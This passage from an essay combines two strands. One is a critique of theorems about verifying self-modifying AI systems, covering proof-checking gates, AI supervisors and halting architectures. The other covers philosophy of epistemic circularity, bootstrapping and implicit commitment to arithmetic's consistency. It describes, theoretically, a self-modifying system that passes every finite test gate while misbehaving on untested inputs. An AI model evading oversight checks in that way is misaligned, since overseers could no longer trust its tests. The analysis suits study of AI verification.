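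The preprint's theorem as stated doesn't cover this property, because a program that never outputs anything never issues command 13 and so counts as safe. A similar proof would cover it, though, and would again leave the wrapped system's certificate intact. lean-emerald already contains an example of a lasting certificate. If multn and addn are both on its list, a program can switch between them forever, and `jointInv` covers every version.

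Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI system supervise another doesn't help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as expressive as the system it supervises. The same theorem would then apply to the supervisor, to the supervisor's supervisor, and so on. But a small proof checker can verify a proof about a very complex program without reproducing the program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita also assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself, which the supervisor's designers could prevent.

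Another theorem in the preprint is sound as a warning about testing. If a gate tests a system on only finitely many inputs at each step, and passes any system that behaves well on all of them, then some self-modifying system will pass every time while behaving badly on every other input. With such a gate, safety requires an assumption about the untested inputs. A gate that reads the code or checks proofs about it has other evidence.

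### Architectures built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, that is, whether its outputs satisfy a given standard. They propose that designers instead build systems from a finite set of operations proved to be aligned, and require every system to reach a final state in finitely many steps. An algorithm could then list infinitely many systems with proofs of alignment. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, makes the same proposal.

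Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A computer can check any single finite system exhaustively, but no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. This would be a problem for designers who had to settle every such statement, but Melo and colleagues need only one, about systems built from the operations they chose, and it may have a short proof. Gumbau Mezquita's stronger point is that an exhaustive check of even a single finite system can take far too long to be practical.

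Requiring programs to halt also helps less than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. For any program M, one can write a second program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and issues command 13 if M has halted by then. The second program halts on every input, but it is harmless only if M never halts. An algorithm that could decide which always-halting programs are harmless would therefore solve the halting problem. If a program always halts and has only finitely many possible inputs, exhaustive testing works in principle.

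The proposal is workable because it allows only operations with proofs. The result is a sufficiency claim, and it depends on combinations of aligned operations also being aligned. Many ordinary properties don't carry over to combinations. For example, reading a private file and sending a message may each be harmless, but sending the file's contents to a stranger is not. Conservative extension in lean-grey does carry over from single changes to sequences of changes.

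Melo and colleagues also need a function that judges whether an output is acceptable. They call defining this function the outer alignment problem and say the function should capture human values and preferences. If the function is wrong, a system can satisfy every proof and still do something nobody wanted.

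## People who rely on the faculties they are checking

Someone who wonders whether her eyesight is accurate eventually has to look at something to check it. Philosophers worried about this problem long before anyone wrote a self-modifying program. They also asked whether a check that relies on what it is checking can still give a good reason to believe its result, a question the theorems in the earlier sections leave open.

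### Checking the senses with the senses

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks how anyone could justify the claim that sense perception is reliable, by which he means that beliefs based on perception tend to be true in the situations people normally meet.

The simplest argument that perception is reliable uses a track record. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I look and find that you are right. After many such checks, I find that 97% of the beliefs were true and conclude that perception is reliable. But I used perception in every check. A camera wouldn't change this, because someone has to look at the photograph. Even a science of ecology exact enough to predict the goldfinch would rest on earlier observations.

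Less direct arguments have the same problem. Some appeal to the fact that perception helps people predict and control events, others to the fact that different observers usually agree. But people find out that a prediction came true by looking, and that other observers agree by listening to them. Alston thinks such cases "strongly suggest" that no good argument for the reliability of perception can avoid relying on perception. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and he allows that an argument from pure reason, like the one Descartes attempted, might succeed. His claim is therefore weaker than an unverifiability result, which covers every proof available to a system.

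An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is among its premises. The track-record argument isn't, since its premises are about goldfinches and trees. It assumes its conclusion only in the sense that the person who accepts the premises trusts her senses in doing so. Alston calls this epistemic circularity.

He argues that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose you are justified in believing there is a tree in front of you if it looks that way to you, you believe it on that basis, and you have no overriding reason for doubt. Then you don't need a justified belief about perception beforehand. So the premises of the track-record argument can be justified first, and they can then justify the conclusion.

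A critic might also require you to be justified in believing that perception is reliable. Alston answers that one could then ask for a justification of the enlarged condition, and so on without end. If the demand may stop somewhere, it may as well stop at the original condition. This doesn't show that his principle about trees is correct, and he claims only that circularity is no obstacle.

### Being justified and convincing a doubter

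Alston's answer depends on the difference between being justified in a belief and justifying it by argument. The way a colleague looks and talks may justify me in believing that he is angry, even if I can't say what about him made me think so.

The track-record argument can't convince someone who distrusts his senses, because he has no reason to accept its premises about goldfinches. It can help someone who trusts her senses all day but wonders whether she has any reason to, because she already accepts the premises and the argument connects them to the conclusion that her senses are reliable.

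She gets into trouble if she insists on showing that every belief she uses is justified. To show that her belief about a tree is justified, she cites the principle about how things look. To defend that principle, she has to show that perception is reliable, because (Alston assumes) a principle of justification is correct only if the beliefs it approves are mostly true. But whether perception is reliable was her original question, so her argument is logically circular. Alston concludes that nobody can finish this task for any belief. He doesn't think this helps the sceptic, since a person can still defend any particular belief by relying on other beliefs. PA is in a similar position, though for a different reason. It can confirm each of its proofs separately but can't prove that all of them are reliable.

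### Ten readings of one gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel published an example that makes Alston's view look too generous. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads it over ten days. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way to find out how much fuel she has. On the first day she reasons:

1. The gauge reads "full".
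2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge was right today.

On the second day the gauge reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she counts ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but it is hard to say which step is wrong. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge is in fact reliable, so they have to accept line 2. Line 3 follows logically from lines 1 and 2, and ten successes in ten trials are ordinary evidence for a generalisation.

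Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects not just reliabilism but any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before a person has grounds for thinking the source reliable, including Alston's principle about trees. In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010), he replaces the gauge with a test of colour vision. Someone holds up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so I believe it is red, and I infer that my colour vision worked. After enough cards I conclude that my colour vision is reliable, though I have checked my judgements only against themselves.

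### What the replies cost

Vogel's own reply is to ban any rule for forming beliefs from justifying the belief that the rule is reliable, or any belief that supports this conclusion. Cohen tests the ban by imagining an oracle that tells him his colour vision is reliable if it is ever right a certain number of times in a row. Suppose the cards justify him in believing that it has been right that often. It then follows by logic alone that his colour vision is reliable. If the ban still applies, he is justified in believing two statements but not in believing what obviously follows from them. If the ban covers only generalisations from samples, it permits the conclusion, which is as absurd as before.

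Taken literally, the ban would also mean that Cohen isn't justified in believing that the first card is red, because that belief supports the conclusion about colour vision. It would prevent people from using induction's past successes to support induction too, even if they had verified each success independently.

Barnett thinks Roxanne goes wrong earlier, at line 2 on the first day, because she shouldn't trust an unverified gauge about anything, including the fuel level. He compares her to Raymond, who visits an island where some people always answer questions correctly, some always answer wrongly and some answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger which kind he is and believes the reply. His method is as poor as accepting a theory because it proves its own consistency, but Barnett thinks the problem is that Raymond had no reason to believe the stranger on any subject, rather than that he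 asked about the stranger's own reliability.

Requiring evidence that a source is reliable before trusting it works well for strangers and gauges, which we can check in other ways. Roxanne could check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. But nobody can check perception as a whole without relying on perception, so if every source needs such evidence first, no perceptual belief is ever justified.

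Crispin Wright proposed in 2004 that people are entitled to accept certain basic methods as reliable without any evidence. *Tell Me You Love Me* explains that, on this view, Roxanne would still need evidence for her gauge but not for her eyesight. The colour cards would add nothing, because she was entitled to trust her eyesight before the test. The drawback is that her belief that perception is reliable would then be legitimate without being supported by anything. Someone also has to say which methods qualify, and a person whose senses had always misled her would seem to have the same entitlement as everyone else.

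Cohen argues that we have a reason to trust our faculties, whereas Wright claims an entitlement. Before looking at a card, I can suppose that it looks red. By the rule that lets me trust appearances, I infer that it is red. I then drop the supposition and conclude that if the card looks red, it is red. I can do this with my eyes shut, so any support that the cards seem to give my colour vision was available before the test. This explains why the test seems empty, but it means that, without observing anything, a person can have a reason to believe a fact about the world that could have been otherwise. Cohen concedes that this has an air of "pulling the rabbit out of the hat". He replies that everyone who accepts fallible rules of inference has the same problem.

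The remaining option is to accept Roxanne's reasoning, at least if her gauge is in fact reliable. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping is open to scepticism, so this option may be worth accepting despite its consequences. Titelbaum illustrates them with an example. A king hears a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester, on pain of death, to tell tales of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The rumour happens to be true, and so are the tales. If true tales from a reliable teller were enough, the king would now be justified in believing the rumour, even though he knew in advance that he would hear such tales whether or not the rumour was true.

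Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. It meets three conditions:

- The claim isn't justified for the investigator at the start.
- He knows that he won't end up justified in denying it.
- He knows that if it is true, he will end up justified in believing it.

He argues that no correct theory of justification allows this, except in a few cases such as memory loss. Reliabilists can avoid it by denying that justification carries over to logical consequences, or by granting entitlements. Holding that people can always tell when they lack justification would also avoid it, but reliabilists can hardly accept that, because a gauge can be faulty without giving any sign.

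Cohen concedes that the card test gives some evidence for his colour vision, because the cards might have seemed to change colour while he was looking at them, and they didn't. But this is far too little evidence to establish that his colour vision is reliable.

### Must a mathematician accept Con(PA)?

If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, a mathematician who accepts all its axioms can't derive Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, from them. According to the implicit commitment thesis, which goes back to Solomon Feferman, accepting PA still commits her to Con(PA), and perhaps to reflection principles for PA.

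The thesis is attractive because the alternative seems odd. Without the step from "PA proves S" to S, the mathematician would be like Weaver's machine, which has to work through its assistant's proof before it can rely on the result. She also seems to have an argument for Con(PA):

1. Every axiom of PA is true.
2. The rules of inference lead only from truths to truths.
3. So, by induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is true.
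4. The sentence 0 = 1 isn't true, so PA doesn't prove it.

Line 3 goes beyond PA. PA has induction only for formulas of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem no such formula defines arithmetical truth. If she accepts induction because she thinks it holds for every meaningful property of numbers, she should accept line 3. If she accepts it only for formulas of arithmetic, she can accept lines 1 and 2 without accepting line 3. So whether she must accept Con(PA) depends on why she accepted PA.

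Walter Dean's 2015 objection concerns people whose reasons for accepting a theory don't extend to its consistency. William Tait identified finitary mathematics, the part that avoids completed infinities, with what primitive recursive arithmetic proves. Someone who accepts that theory because it is finitary has no finitary reason to accept its consistency statement, since the theory doesn't prove it. Daniel Isaacson defended a similar position about PA. Colclough (2024) points out that the thesis is incompatible with the idea that one may rationally accept such a theory and nothing beyond it.

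Later writers have defended the thesis in weaker and stronger forms. Nicolai and Piazza, in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, argue that accepting a theory commits people only to a fixed core of minimal soundness requirements, which Tait and Isaacson could also accept. Starting from the certainty people attach to mathematical proof, Brauer (2022) defends a commitment to local reflection, which includes Con(PA). Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment*, derive uniform reflection from assumptions about commitment that look weak, so anyone who defends a weaker commitment has to reject one of them.

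Even if the mathematician is committed to Con(PA), she may have no reason to believe it, since people are also committed to the consequences of their foolish beliefs. Some philosophers therefore apply Wright's idea to mathematics. On their view, the mathematician's work presupposes that PA is consistent, because proofs from inconsistent axioms are worthless, and she may rely on this presupposition without evidence as long as there is no reason to doubt it. *On Reflection*, an article in the Philosophical Quarterly, examines how someone reflects on this presupposition. It doesn't claim that the same process leads to knowledge of stronger principles such as uniform reflection. This restriction matters because a consistent theory can still prove false sentences.

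### Using induction to examine induction

In the essay *My Kind of Reflection*, on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky is more permissive than Vogel. He thinks people may use induction to estimate whether induction will keep working, and may use Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) to examine Occam's razor. He reached this view by thinking about an AI that rewrites its own code. Such an AI can judge a change to the part that performs induction only with its present reasoning. He also cites E. T. Jaynes's principle that a calculation should use all available information, which gives no reason to set induction aside when the question is about induction.

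The obvious objection is that this is circular, and that a bad method could defend itself in the same way. A counter-inductivist, for example, expects that whatever has happened so far will stop happening. His predictions have nearly always failed, so by his own rule he concludes that they are about to succeed.

Yudkowsky answers that a justification that passes through questions about one's own methods isn't the same as ordinary circular logic, but he admits that he hasn't formalised the difference. Alston's distinction explains part of the difference, because the inductivist's premises are past successes and don't include "induction is reliable". But the counter-inductivist's premises are past failures and don't include "counter-induction is reliable", so the distinction doesn't separate the good method from the bad one. Neither argument should persuade a person who hasn't yet chosen between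 the two methods.

Yudkowsky doesn't treat self-agreement as evidence either. If someone draws a map of a city from imagination and makes four copies, the five maps agree but are all wrong. He thinks the point of examining one's methods is to improve them. For example, people have used some parts of their judgement to correct their sense of what is simple. To most people, an angry god seems a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. But after learning more about how the universe works, people began to measure simplicity mathematically, and by that measure the equations are simpler.

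He also uses induction's past successes only as evidence of whether it works, not to explain *why* it works, and he agrees that "because induction works" would be a circular answer to that second question.

### Assumptions that can turn out false

People sometimes have to assume a method is reliable to use it at all, but they may still be able to discover that it isn't. Titelbaum cites an old idea in epistemology, that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have undermined the claim. Roxanne's ten-day check of the gauge fails this test because she compares each reading with a belief she copied from it. She gets ten matches whether or not the gauge works, so the matches don't change the probability that it works.

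She could do better even without a dipstick. Suppose she drives every day, knows that nobody has refuelled the car, and writes down the reading each evening as full, ¾, ½ or ¼. If the gauge works, the readings never rise. If the needle is broken and points to one of the four marks at random each evening, ten readings pass without a rise only about once in 3,700 attempts. If she initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, ten readings without a rise should make her more than 99.9% confident that the gauge works. A single rise would mean that the gauge is faulty or that somebody has refuelled the car after all.

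She still learns the fuel level only from the gauge, but the gauge can now fail the check. The check can't reveal every fault, because a needle stuck at "full" would pass, and so would one that always shows a quarter of a tank too much.

The colour test can be improved in the same way. Suppose each card has the name of its colour printed on the back, and I turn it over after making my judgement. I use my eyes both times, so the test is still circular in Alston's sense, but if I can't tell red from green, my judgements will soon fail to match the names on the backs. Alston's goldfinch argument, unlike Roxanne's, could also have turned up errors. I could have looked out of the window and seen something different from what you saw, and in his example 3% of the beliefs did turn out false.

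Mathematicians can find errors in this way too. If PA is inconsistent, some finite derivation from its own axioms ends in a contradiction, and anyone who finds that derivation can check it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that the axioms and rules of Gottlob Frege's system of logic led to a contradiction. Frege had presupposed that his system was consistent, as number theorists do with PA, and Russell's result ended any entitlement he had to that presupposition. In 2011 Edward Nelson, who doubted PA's consistency, announced that he had found a contradiction in it, but he withdrew the claim after Terence Tao pointed out an error in the argument.

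Consistent theories with false axioms are harder to detect, but some can be recognized by what they prove. A theory that proves its own inconsistency, such as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", can't be sound, because either it is inconsistent or it has proved a false sentence.

This test also fails to detect some errors. An example is the theory formed by adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to PA. If ZFC is consistent, that axiom is false, but the theory doesn't prove its own inconsistency, so someone who relied on this test alone would not notice the error.
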